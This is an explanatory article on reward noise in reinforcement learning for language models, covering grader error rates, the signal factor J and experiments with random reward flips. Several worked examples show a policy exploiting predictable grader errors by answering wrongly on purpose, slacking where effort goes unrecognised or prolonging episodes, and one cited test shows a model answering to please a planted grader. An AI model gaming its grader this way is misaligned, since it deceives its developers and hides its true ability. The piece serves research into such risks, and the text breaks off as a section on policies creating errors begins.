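# Is reward noise that looks random to developers unexploitable by capable policies?

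## What is reward noise, and random to whom?

Reward noise is error in the scores used in reinforcement learning, the training method in which an AI system attempts a task, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Developers use this method to make language models better at mathematics, programming and answering questions. The scores come from people, programs such as unit tests, or other models, all of which make mistakes. People often argue that mistakes without a pattern are fairly harmless. If nobody can predict an error, no goal or habit of the model can earn extra reward from it, so the errors slow training down but don't teach the model to cater to the scorer. How well this argument holds depends on what "random" means, and people use the word in several senses.

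### How training turns scores into behaviour

The model in training is the *policy*: a rule that turns what it observes into actions or answers. One attempt at a task, ending in a score, is an *episode*, and whatever assigns the score is the *grader*. In a popular family of methods the policy writes several answers to the same task, and the training program compares them with one another. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, give the usual formula. If the answers earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

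$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the $G$ rewards, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread), and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The program then adjusts the policy's internal weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

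*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on arithmetic such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. Suppose the policy writes four answers to this problem, two right and two wrong. A perfect grader gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the grader mistakenly accepts one of the wrong answers, the mean reward rises to 0.75, the three accepted answers each get an advantage of about +0.58, and the fourth gets −1.73. The update then strengthens the accepted wrong answer as much as the two right ones, along with whatever else that answer contained, such as a habit of rounding or an opening phrase. This happens whether or not the policy detects the mistake, because the program uses the score to change the weights after the episode is over.

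The *true reward*, $r^*$, is the reward the developer meant to give, and the *observed reward*, $\tilde r$, is the one the grader gave. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that earns a reward, and a *false negative* is a right answer that earns none. For example, a checker that compares strings gives a false negative when it rejects "0.5" because its answer key has "1/2". The two error rates can differ a lot. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The *signal factor* J is one minus the sum of the two rates, about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the model. It is the share of the difference in true reward between right and wrong answers that remains, on average, in the observed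 reward. The developer decides what the true reward depends on, so if valid reasoning matters as well as the final answer, a right answer reached through faulty steps is also a false positive.

### Three meanings of "random"

The formal definition in this literature comes from Egashira and colleagues. Write $x$ for the task and $y$ for the answer. An error is random noise when it is independent of both, given the true reward:

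$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, x, y) = P(\tilde r \mid r^*)$$

Experimenters usually produce random reward noise by computing the correct verdict and then flipping it with a fixed probability. Systematic error, by contrast, depends on the task and the answer. For example, a grader errs systematically if it accepts any number close enough to the correct one, or any answer containing a certain keyword. Under random noise, the false-positive and false-negative rates stay constant through training because the flips don't depend on what the policy does. Under systematic error, these rates can change as the policy learns to trigger the errors or avoid them.

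A change in a grader's overall error rate does not prove that its errors follow a pattern. Errors can be random given the true reward, yet their overall rate can still change with how often the policy is right. Suppose a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers at random and never rejects a right one. It misjudges 16% of all answers when the policy gets 20% right, and 2% when the policy gets 90% right, although the errors are equally random in both cases.

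Developers of real systems seldom know whether this condition holds. When they describe grading errors as random, they may mean any of the following:

1. No known pattern: the developers examined some errors and found nothing that linked them.
2. Independence from task and answer: the errors fall without regard to what the task was or what the policy wrote.
3. Unpredictability to the policy: nobody with the policy's information and computing power could estimate where the grader will err any better than the average error rates allow.

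Only unpredictability to the policy supports the argument that noise favours no motivation. The other two are easier to check, but neither guarantees that the policy cannot predict the noise.

"No known pattern" means only that developers haven't found one, perhaps because they looked too coarsely. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without an answer key that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would have missed that the errors depended on difficulty.

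Independence from the task and answer is a stronger condition, but a policy may still be able to predict errors that meet it. If a rater grades answers as they arrive and grows careless late in the evening, and the tasks come in shuffled order, the errors are unrelated to the task or the answer. A policy that has access to the time can still tell when they are likely.

The gap also opens the other way. Imagine a program that runs each task and answer through a cipher with a secret key and flips the reward whenever the result ends in certain digits. Now the task and the answer fix the error completely, yet a policy without the key cannot foresee the verdict on any answer that it has not already tried. (If the same answer to the same task comes round twice, the verdict repeats, and training could pick that up.)

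The argument therefore needs a broader definition than the formula above. A *random error* is one that, given the true reward, is independent of the task, the answer and everything else the policy can observe. No policy, however capable, can predict such an error. The cipher's errors are not random in this strict sense, but they are nearly as unpredictable to a policy that cannot break the cipher.

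An error is *predictable* if its rate or direction can be estimated from something the policy can observe. A predictable error is *exploitable* if it also lets the policy earn more observed reward than it would by doing the task as intended. Many predictable errors are not exploitable. For example, if a grader rejects every answer on some topic, the policy can predict the rejection but can't gain from it, because the developer chooses the topics. Exploitable false positives usually have a *trigger*, a property of the answer that causes the grader to err, and the policy must be able to produce it often enough for training to reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues built some graders with triggers that their models mostly failed to use.

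### Randomness depends on the predictor

Philosophers and computer scientists have made the general point about randomness without discussing rewards. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is unpredictability*, treats an event as random for a particular predictor when the predictor's knowledge of the present state doesn't change the event's probability. Calude and Longo (2015), in *Classical, quantum and biological randomness as relative unpredictability*, similarly define randomness as unpredictability "with respect to an intended theory and measurement". On either view, the claim that "these errors are random" is incomplete unless it says to whom they are random.

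The pseudorandom number generator is the standard example. This is a program that stretches a short string, the seed, into a long string of digits that look like coin tosses. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, set out the definition that cryptographers use. Let $G$ turn a seed $s$ of $k$ bits into $n$ bits, let $u$ be a truly random string of the same length, and let $D$ be any test that reads a string and outputs 0 or 1. Then $G$ is a pseudorandom generator if, for every test that runs in polynomial time (roughly, every feasible test), the difference

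$$\left| \Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] - \Pr[D(u) = 1] \right|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any power of $1/k$ as the seed gets longer. An equivalent condition is that no feasible program, given the digits so far, predicts the next bit noticeably better than a guess. Yet anyone who holds the seed can run $G$ and write down the whole string in advance. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist and have not proved it.

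Many everyday generators fall well short of that standard. A linear congruential generator computes each number from the last by the rule $x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m$. With $a = 5$, $c = 3$, $m = 16$ and a starting value of 7, it produces 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, and then repeats. Each of the sixteen numbers appears once per cycle, so the sequence passes a test that counts frequencies. But odd and even numbers always alternate, and anyone who works out the rule can predict every term.

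Neural networks can learn such rules from examples. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), transformers (the type of network behind current language models) learned to continue linear congruential sequences whose multipliers and increments were not in their training data, for moduli as large as $2^{32}$. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) studies a harder family, permuted congruential generators, which scramble the output of the same rule with shifts, rotations and truncations to pass statistical tests. When the generators had a 16-bit internal state, networks trained on one type of generator predicted the next number almost perfectly after seeing 128 numbers of a new sequence. In a related test on truncated sequences, the network was given only one bit of each number and still reached about 95% accuracy by the 256th number,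 compared with 50% for guessing.

Whether a modest network can predict a generator of this design depends on the generator's size. The network had to see more numbers before it became reliable as the modulus $m$ increased, with the count growing as $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{m}$. For moduli of $2^{20}$ and above, training stalled unless the experimenters started the network on smaller generators. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used programming library, belongs to the same family and has a 128-bit state. If the square-root rule held that far, a network would need to see about $2^{63}$ numbers, or nine billion billion, before it could reliably predict the next one.

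Noise that passes statistical tests for randomness may also still be predictable. In *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025), a transformer-based generator passed most of the randomness tests designed by NIST, the US standards institute, yet anyone with that network and its inputs could presumably rerun it and get the same output. Each test checks only for certain patterns, and a more capable predictor may check for others.

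If a developer flips rewards on purpose, using a strong random number generator and a secret seed, even a very capable policy should be unable to predict the errors. But errors that arise naturally in grading may be predictable, since nobody designed them to be hard to predict.

### What the policy can see

A policy often has information that an analyst of its grader's errors did not use. For example, the analyst may have sorted errors by subject and length, while the policy reads the full text of the task, including the ambiguous phrase or misprint that caused a mistake in the answer key. The policy also has its own reasoning, which many graders ignore because they check only the final answer. That reasoning gives some indication of whether a right answer came from a derivation or a guess. The policy may have a usable estimate of its own uncertainty, which matters if graders err most on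 the tasks that the policy also finds hard. An agent that works with a computer may also see the time, error messages from its tools, or files that belong to the grading program.

Sometimes the grader's preferences are visible in the model's input. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, describes a test in which a model had to produce a random odd number. A seemingly stray block of metadata in its input showed a "grader" that rewarded even numbers. The model, a late checkpoint from training aimed at capabilities, reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4. The case shows that a policy can act on details outside the task itself, but because the researchers planted the clue, it does not show how often real training tasks contain one.

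Developers have information that the policy lacks. They may know which rater scored which answer, or have a second rating of the same answer. If one rater in ten is careless and the policy can't tell who will read its work, developers can see a clear pattern in errors that look close to random to the policy. So developers can't determine whether the policy can predict or exploit the noise just by checking whether they see a pattern in it themselves.

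### The motivations at stake

The argument about harmless noise is about which motivations training strengthens. "Motivation" here is a tool for predicting behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects among them, uses the word for any pattern in a model that favours actions the model expects to lead to a certain result. The definition doesn't specify how the model represents that result internally.

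The *intended motivation* is a disposition to do the task as the developer meant it. *Reward-seeking* is a disposition to do whatever the policy expects the grader to reward in the current episode. *Scheming* is seeking reward in training as a means to goals beyond the episode, such as gaining influence after the developers release the model. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking whether it pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or for some further purpose, so their term includes much of scheming as defined here.

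A policy with the intended motivation, a reward-seeker and a schemer can all behave identically while the grader is correct. But if a unit test requires a wrong output, a policy that recognises the flaw has to choose between correct code and code that passes. The policy with the intended motivation then gives up reward that the reward-seeker or the schemer would collect. A policy that cannot recognise the flaw never faces this choice.

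## Why would unpredictable noise favour no motivation?

Training can strengthen a motivation only through the rewards that the resulting behaviour earns. Suppose nobody with the policy's information can predict where the grader will err. A reward-seeker can then raise its expected reward only by giving correct answers more often. An equally capable policy that simply wants to do the task well aims for the same answers. The grader errs equally often on both, so they earn the same reward on average and the errors favour neither motivation.

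Gupta and Joshi state the core of this argument, which is that training can teach a policy to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones. The claim that unpredictable noise favours no motivation goes further. It follows from the definitions in the previous section and a short calculation, which also shows that the claim holds only if the grader is better than chance.

### Expected reward under random error

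Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the grader as a channel that sometimes flips the correct verdict. Let $\rho_0$ be the false-positive rate and $\rho_1$ the false-negative rate. When errors are random, a wrong answer ($r^* = 0$) earns a reward with probability $\rho_0$, and a right one ($r^* = 1$) with probability $1 - \rho_1$. Putting the two cases into one line gives

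$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho_0 (1 - r^*) + (1 - \rho_1)\, r^* = \rho_0 + (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\, r^* = \rho_0 + J r^*$$

so expected observed reward is the false-positive rate plus J times the true reward. Now let $a(\pi)$ be the share of tasks that a policy $\pi$ gets right. Its average observed reward is $\rho_0 + J a(\pi)$, and the difference between any two policies is

$$J \, [\, a(\pi_1) - a(\pi_2) \,]$$

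The false-positive rate cancels out. As long as J is above zero, the policy that is right more often also earns more reward, regardless of either policy's motivation.

If a grader has 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7. A right answer receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. A policy that gets 90% of tasks right therefore averages 0.73, and one that gets 60% right averages 0.52. The noise shrinks the gap between them from 0.30 to 0.21 but doesn't change their order. The highest possible average is 0.80, which requires getting every task right. A reward-seeker that somehow learned the grader's exact error rates would conclude that it should answer correctly, which a policy with the intended motivation would do anyway. Modelling the grader gives the reward-seeker no advantage, and puts it at a disadvantage if the modelling uses up effort that the task needed.

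A developer who knows both rates can undo the noise on average. Cai and colleagues replace each observed reward with $(\tilde r - \rho_0)/J$. In the example, a reward of 1 becomes about 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes about −0.14, so the corrected rewards average exactly 1 over right answers and 0 over wrong ones. The correction doesn't recover the verdict on any single answer, and the corrected rewards vary more around the true values as J gets smaller.

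The straight-line relation depends on rewards being right-or-wrong. With partial credit, errors can be random in the strict sense and still favour one kind of behaviour. For example, a grader might always mark perfect and worthless answers correctly, but give half-right answers full marks 40% of the time and nothing otherwise. A policy that always produces half-right work then averages 0.4, while one that is fully right half the time and fully wrong the other half averages 0.5, although both have the same average true reward. The argument holds only if the expected observed reward rises in a straight line with the true reward.

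### When the grader is no better than chance

At J = 0, right and wrong answers earn the same reward on average. This happens when a grader tosses a coin to decide, or when it accepts 30% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Every policy then earns the same average reward, however accurate it is, so the rewards give training no consistent direction.

When J is below zero, wrong answers earn more than right ones. If a grader accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 50% of right ones, J is −0.1, and a wrong answer earns 0.6 on average while a right one earns 0.5. A reward-seeker that works this out will answer wrongly on purpose and earn more than a policy with the intended motivation. The errors are still random in the strict sense, but a policy can exploit them if it knows whether its answer is right, which it often does. Unpredictable errors therefore favour no motivation only when J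 is above zero. A developer would probably notice a grader that was worse than chance overall, but a decent grader may still be worse than chance on some kinds of task.

### Experiments with random flips

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how a policy should change over the course of training when the program compares answers within a group. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer, then in the simplest case

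$$\dot p = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

where $\dot p$ is the rate at which $p$ changes, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J alone decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. With J above zero, noise changes how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate".

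Dividing by $\sigma(p)$ makes the slowdown depend on the policy's accuracy. With the 10% and 20% error rates from before, the expected advantage of right answers over wrong ones is about 70% of its noise-free size when the policy gets half its answers right, but only about 47% when it gets 90% right. When nearly every answer is right, a perfect grader's rewards hardly vary but a noisy grader's still do, and dividing by this larger spread shrinks the update.

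To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They ran each solution against unit tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They did five runs of 1,410 updates for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
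|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change fits the theory in every row. As Rad and colleagues acknowledge, the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up, so the experiment supports the claim that noise slows learning much better than the claim that it leaves the end result unchanged. The collapse at J = −0.1 is also steeper than such a small negative value would suggest. Rad and colleagues suspect that the effective J was lower because their software cut off over-long answers and scored them as zero.

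The two rows at J = 0.3 differ because false positives did more damage than false negatives. Dividing by $\sigma(p)$ may explain part of this. When most answers are wrong, as they were here, a grader that accepts 70% of wrong answers produces rewards that vary a lot, so the division makes the program's updates smaller.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found much greater tolerance for noise in mathematics. They trained the larger Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems, with four answers to each, and flipped rewards by question, so that all four answers to an affected question got the wrong reward. With 40% of questions flipped, where J is only 0.2, the model still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% under clean rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

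Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, did far worse in the same set-up. Its MATH-500 accuracy fell to zero with 30% of questions flipped. J is 0.4 at that point, so the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning ability, but whatever the cause, J alone doesn't determine the outcome.

Lv and colleagues chose to flip whole questions because they expected that flipping individual answers would only slow training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared the two directly in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, and their results suggest that individual flips do more harm. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and scored it on 90 others by the average share of tests passed, with a small penalty for badly formatted answers. At a flip rate of 10%, the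 final score was 0.883 when a flip reversed every test result for every answer to a question, close to the clean score of 0.884. It was 0.863 when a flip reversed all the results for a single answer, and 0.852 when each test result flipped independently. The last two figures come from only two runs each, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

All these kinds of noise have the same effect on expected reward. If $p$ is now the flip rate, an answer that deserves $r$ gets $p + (1-2p)r$ on average. Their effects differ once the program compares the answers with one another. Reversing a whole group turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$, so the average advantage is $(1-2p)A$, which is weaker but still has the right sign. If all the answers in a group are right, reversing them all leaves them tied and the program makes no update. Flipping only one breaks the tie, and the program makes that right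 answer less likely. Such updates favour nothing in the long run, because they affect all right answers equally often, but they make training less steady.

Plesner and colleagues found that whole-group flips reduced performance by an average of at most one point at flip rates up to 20%, and by two points at 30%. Performance dropped substantially at 40% and above. The uncertainty is larger than the losses. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

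Noise did more harm in other set-ups. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) in which independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and penalised the policy for moving away from the starting model. They also left out clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change an answer's probability. A short test that restored clipping recovered about 6 points. Gupta and Joshi also report that uncorrected noise in the experiments of Cai and colleagues lowered final accuracy and damaged abilities outside the task. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9. Some of the noise in those experiments depended on the format of the answer, so purely random errors may not explain all of the damage. Egashira and colleagues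 mostly saw delay under random errors.

These experiments all measured accuracy, and models usually kept improving when J was above zero, which supports the calculation. But none measured which motivations the models had at the end, so the claim about motivations still depends on the derivation.

### Random noise weakens selection

The calculation shows that random noise doesn't reorder policies but does shrink the differences in reward between them. Any disposition that makes the policy perform worse, such as laziness or an aim that competes with the task, therefore loses the policy less reward when J is small. In the earlier example, a policy that got 60% of tasks right trailed one that got 90% right by 0.30 under a perfect grader. With J at 0.2, the level at which Lv and colleagues' model still did well, it trails by 0.06.

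How much this matters depends on what else constrains the policy. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty the policy no longer reaches perfect accuracy. It settles at a point that depends on J, and at J = 0 it stays at the starting model.

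A simplified case gives a sense of scale. Suppose the starting model acts on one of two dispositions at random: a careless one 80% of the time, which gets 60% of tasks right, and a careful one 20% of the time, which gets 90% right. Training can only change how often each occurs. The best trade-off between reward and penalty gives disposition $i$ a weight of

$$w_i \propto w_i^{0} \, e^{J a_i / \beta}$$

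where $w_i^0$ is its starting share and $a_i$ its accuracy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the shares come out as follows.

| J | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.0 | 20% | 80% |

A perfect grader makes the careful disposition dominant, while a very noisy one leaves the model mostly as it was. The noise does not favour carelessness, since the same noise would have left a mostly careful model mostly careful. Random noise preserves the dispositions the model starts with, good or bad, against selection pressure that would otherwise have changed them.

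In theory, longer training can make up for the noise if the penalty is absent. Rad and colleagues estimate that at J = 0.5 a policy needs roughly twice as much computation to follow the same path. Longer training doesn't help with the penalty in place, because the end point of training has moved.

Starting dispositions matter even when the grader is perfect. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several methods all give right answers, training concentrates on whichever was most common at the start. Methods the policy never tries can't become more common. If this carries over to motivations, and the intended motivation and reward-seeking both produce right answers, training could amplify whichever was more common at the start. This is an extrapolation, because Rad and colleagues analysed ways of solving problems and not motivations, but it suggests that two motivations with equal rewards may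 not stay equally common.

Evidence also suggests that apparent tolerance of noise partly reflects what a model could already do. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored correctness and rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using 40 stock phrases like "first, I need to". The model still peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500, before its answers grew so long that the length limit cut them off. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly draws out reasoning that the model learned in earlier training. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly reports that noisy rewards work only when a model is already well suited to the task, and that accurate rewards work best in every case.

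### Rewards with no information at all

A coin-toss reward is the extreme case. J is zero, so the calculation predicts no consistent change, and Rad and colleagues' model gained only 0.6 points in that condition. But Gupta and Joshi describe a much larger gain from *Spurious Rewards* (2026), by Shao and colleagues. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

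Researchers disagree about why. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how much each update can change a word's probability, in proportion to its current probability. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6%, whereas a word at 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards push words up and down equally often, but clipping blocks more of the upward pushes on rare words, so behaviour that is already common can become more common. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to reason in the style of computer code, which helped it on these problems, and on this account random rewards strengthened that tendency.

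Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems (contamination). Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Training on random rewards may therefore have mostly helped the model recall memorised answers.

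A third group of researchers attributes the gains to the strength of the model. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal. They also report gains on models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen's training data can't explain. *Mirage or Method?* gives some support to this view, finding that a model's fit to the task mattered more than contamination alone. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

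Noise can therefore favour no motivation and still have an effect. Rewards that carried no information about correctness changed what a model did, and on each of these explanations the direction of the change came from something the model already had. If the clipping account is right, random noise would still give reward-seeking no special advantage, but it could entrench reward-seeking in a model where it was already common.

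## When does predicting an error let a policy profit from it?

The argument that reward noise is harmless depends on the policy being unable to predict where the grader will err. A policy that can predict these errors benefits from doing so only when the prediction changes which behaviour earns the most reward.

Let $z$ be any feature that the policy can detect, such as the topic of the task or the length of the answer, and let the grader's error rates depend on it. The formula for expected reward then holds separately for each value of $z$:

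$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*, z] = \rho_0(z) + J(z)\, r^*$$

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) uses a similar definition for training on human comparisons. The chance that a rater picks the wrong behaviour from a pair is a function of the features of both, and uniform random noise is the special case in which this function is constant.

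### What the policy can choose and what it can only detect

If the policy cannot change $z$, $\rho_0(z)$ is the same for every answer it could give and cancels as before, so only $J(z)$ matters. If the policy can change $z$, $\rho_0(z)$ no longer cancels, because the policy can move towards values of $z$ where the grader accepts more wrong answers.

The same distinction applies when training compares several answers to one task. Subtracting the group's average reward removes any bonus that comes from features of the task, because all the answers share them, but it doesn't remove a bonus that only some of the answers receive.

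| Feature of | Examples | Can the policy choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Topic, difficulty, an ambiguous phrase | No, unless it selects or writes its own tasks |
| The answer | Length, polish, language, a keyword | Yes, as far as its abilities allow |
| The circumstances | Time of day, which rater is on duty, how long the episode runs | Mostly no, though an agent may be able to delay or prolong its work |

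Real graders also err more on some tasks and answers than on others, but the worked examples below use only invented numbers to make the consequences easier to follow. Unless stated otherwise, the task determines whether an episode is short or long, and the policy can detect the length but not change it.

### Errors that leave the right answer on top

Suppose 75% of episodes are short and 25% are long. The grader reverses the correct verdict in 2% of short episodes and 34% of long ones, so the average flip rate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 34% = 10%. In a short episode, a right answer earns an average reward of 0.98 and a wrong one earns 0.02. In a long episode, the averages are 0.66 and 0.34. The errors are easy to predict because they are 17 times as common in long episodes. But right answers earn more at both lengths, so a policy that knows all this can do no better than answer correctly.

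Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved a general version of this for programs that sort items into two classes. If each item's label flips with its own probability, always below one half, the most accurate classifier for the noisy labels is also the most accurate for the clean ones. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) extends the condition to any number of classes. The noise must leave every item's most likely label unchanged, and no weaker condition is enough.

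Menon and colleagues also bound the loss in true accuracy when learning is imperfect. If the highest flip rate is $f_{\max}$, a classifier whose noisy accuracy is $\delta$ below the best possible has a true accuracy at most $\delta / (1 - 2 f_{\max})$ below the best possible. In the example, a policy whose observed reward is within 0.01 of the maximum has a true accuracy within about 0.03 of the best.

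These results assume that the learner can treat every item separately. A less flexible learner may favor a less accurate method even though right answers always earn more than wrong ones. Suppose the policy has to use one method for everything. Method A solves 90% of short tasks and 50% of long ones, while method B solves 85% and 70%. B is more accurate overall, at 81.25% compared with 80%. But A earns more observed reward, 0.788 compared with 0.768, because success on a long task counts for only a third as much as success on a short one. With a uniform flip rate of 10%, B would have earned more. The policy doesn't predict anything here. If it could tell the two lengths apart, it could use A on short tasks and B on long ones, and both its reward and its true accuracy would rise.

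The result also changes if the policy can choose the episode's length. A policy with only a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.212 in a short episode and 0.404 in a long one, so it would gain by prolonging the episode until the grader becomes unreliable. The two lengths give equal expected reward when the chance of being right is 50%. Above that, the policy does better in short episodes, where the grader recognises good work.

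### Errors that make wrong answers pay

Now suppose the flip rate is 60% on one topic, which makes up a tenth of episodes, and 4.4% on all others, so the average is again about 10%. On the other topics, a right answer earns 0.956 on average and a wrong one 0.044. On the 60% topic, a right answer earns 0.4 on average and a wrong one 0.6. A policy that always answers correctly averages about 0.900. A policy that deliberately answers wrongly on the 60% topic averages about 0.920, although only 90% of its answers are correct.

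The overall signal factor is about 0.80 in this example, the same as for uniform flips at 10%, so a developer who measured only the average would see nothing wrong. To exploit the errors, the policy has to recognise the topic and know the right answer well enough to avoid it.

A network can retain information about the right answer even when training penalises giving it. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits after replacing every label with a wrong one. The networks scored 0.5% on new images, where guessing would have scored 10%, so their outputs must still have carried information about the true digit. This was supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, but it shows how training on wrong labels can make a capable network reliably wrong.

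The average flip rate limits what a policy can gain this way. Where the flip rate is $f$, answering wrongly gains $2f - 1$ over answering correctly, which is never more than $f$. With an average of 10%, the total gain therefore cannot exceed 0.10, and a flip rate above one half can apply to fewer than 20% of episodes. A policy would reach this limit if it could predict every flip, for example from the seed of the random number generator. It would then answer wrongly only where the grader errs, and earn 1.00, compared with 0.90 for a policy that always answered correctly. The same 10% of errors could thus amount to a uniform 10% for one policy, rates of 60% and 4.4% for a policy that detects the topic, and rates of 100% and 0% for a policy with the seed.

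Developers can use the same information to repair the labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, study training in which raters pick the better of two answers. They estimate the flip probability $\varepsilon$ of each recorded choice from the lengths of the answers, how surprising the text is to the model, and how strongly the model separates the two. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, their method multiplies the usual update by

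$$\frac{(1 - 2\varepsilon)\, p}{(1 - 2\varepsilon)\, p + \varepsilon}$$

The factor is 1 when $\varepsilon$ is zero, 0 when $\varepsilon$ is one half, and negative above that. For a model that is undecided between the answers ($p = 0.5$), it equals $1 - 2\varepsilon$, the signal factor for symmetric flips. A choice with a 34% flip rate then counts 0.32 times as much as one with a flip rate of zero, and a choice with a 60% flip rate counts −0.2 times as much, so training moves against it. Without such a correction, training follows the labels as given, and the correction's accuracy depends on how well $\varepsilon$ is estimated.

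### When knowing the error rate is enough

In the example with short and long episodes, knowing the flip rate was useless because the policy could not tell which verdicts would flip. Knowing the rate becomes useful if right answers take more effort to produce than wrong ones.

Suppose extra effort raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points but makes the answer longer, and a length penalty takes 0.15 off the reward. Under a perfect grader, effort brings in 0.40 for a cost of 0.15. Noise shrinks the benefit and leaves the cost alone:

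| Flip rate | Signal factor J | Benefit of effort | Cost | Does effort pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% everywhere | 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 2% (short episodes) | 0.96 | 0.384 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 34% (long episodes) | 0.32 | 0.128 | 0.15 | No |

A policy that can't tell short episodes from long ones works hard in all of them, because effort brings an average benefit of 0.32. A policy that can tell them apart earns more by slacking in the long ones. It gains only 0.0055 per episode on average, but its overall success rate falls by 10 points. To do this, it only needs a sense of when careful work is likely to go unrecognised, not knowledge of which answers the grader will misjudge.

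Strictly random errors would have the same effect if there were enough of them. At a uniform flip rate above 31.25%, effort would not raise expected reward in any episode. The earlier conclusion that random noise with J above zero leaves the ranking of policies unchanged therefore holds only if the reward depends on correctness alone. When the errors are predictable, a policy may start to slack at a much lower average error rate, because its decision depends on the rate in the current episode.

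Menon and colleagues derive a related limit on their own theorem. Let $\eta$ be the true probability that an item belongs to the positive class, $\bar\eta$ the probability that its noisy label is positive, and $f$ its flip rate. For any threshold $t$,

$$\eta > t \iff \bar\eta > t + f(1 - 2t)$$

The flip rate cancels out at $t = 1/2$, so the most accurate classifier doesn't depend on it. At any other threshold, the right decision depends on each item's flip rate.

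Penalties for wrong answers create such thresholds. In another constructed example, a policy gets 1 if the grader accepts its answer, loses 4 if the grader rejects it, and gets 0 if it declines to answer. With a perfect grader, it should answer whenever it is more than 80% sure. But in the long episodes, the grader accepts even a correct answer only 66% of the time, so the policy earns most by always declining there. A developer might mistake this response to an unreliable grader for excessive caution about long tasks.

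### When the policy creates the errors

So far, the policy has only reacted to errors that were there anyway. With features of the answer, it can produce new ones.

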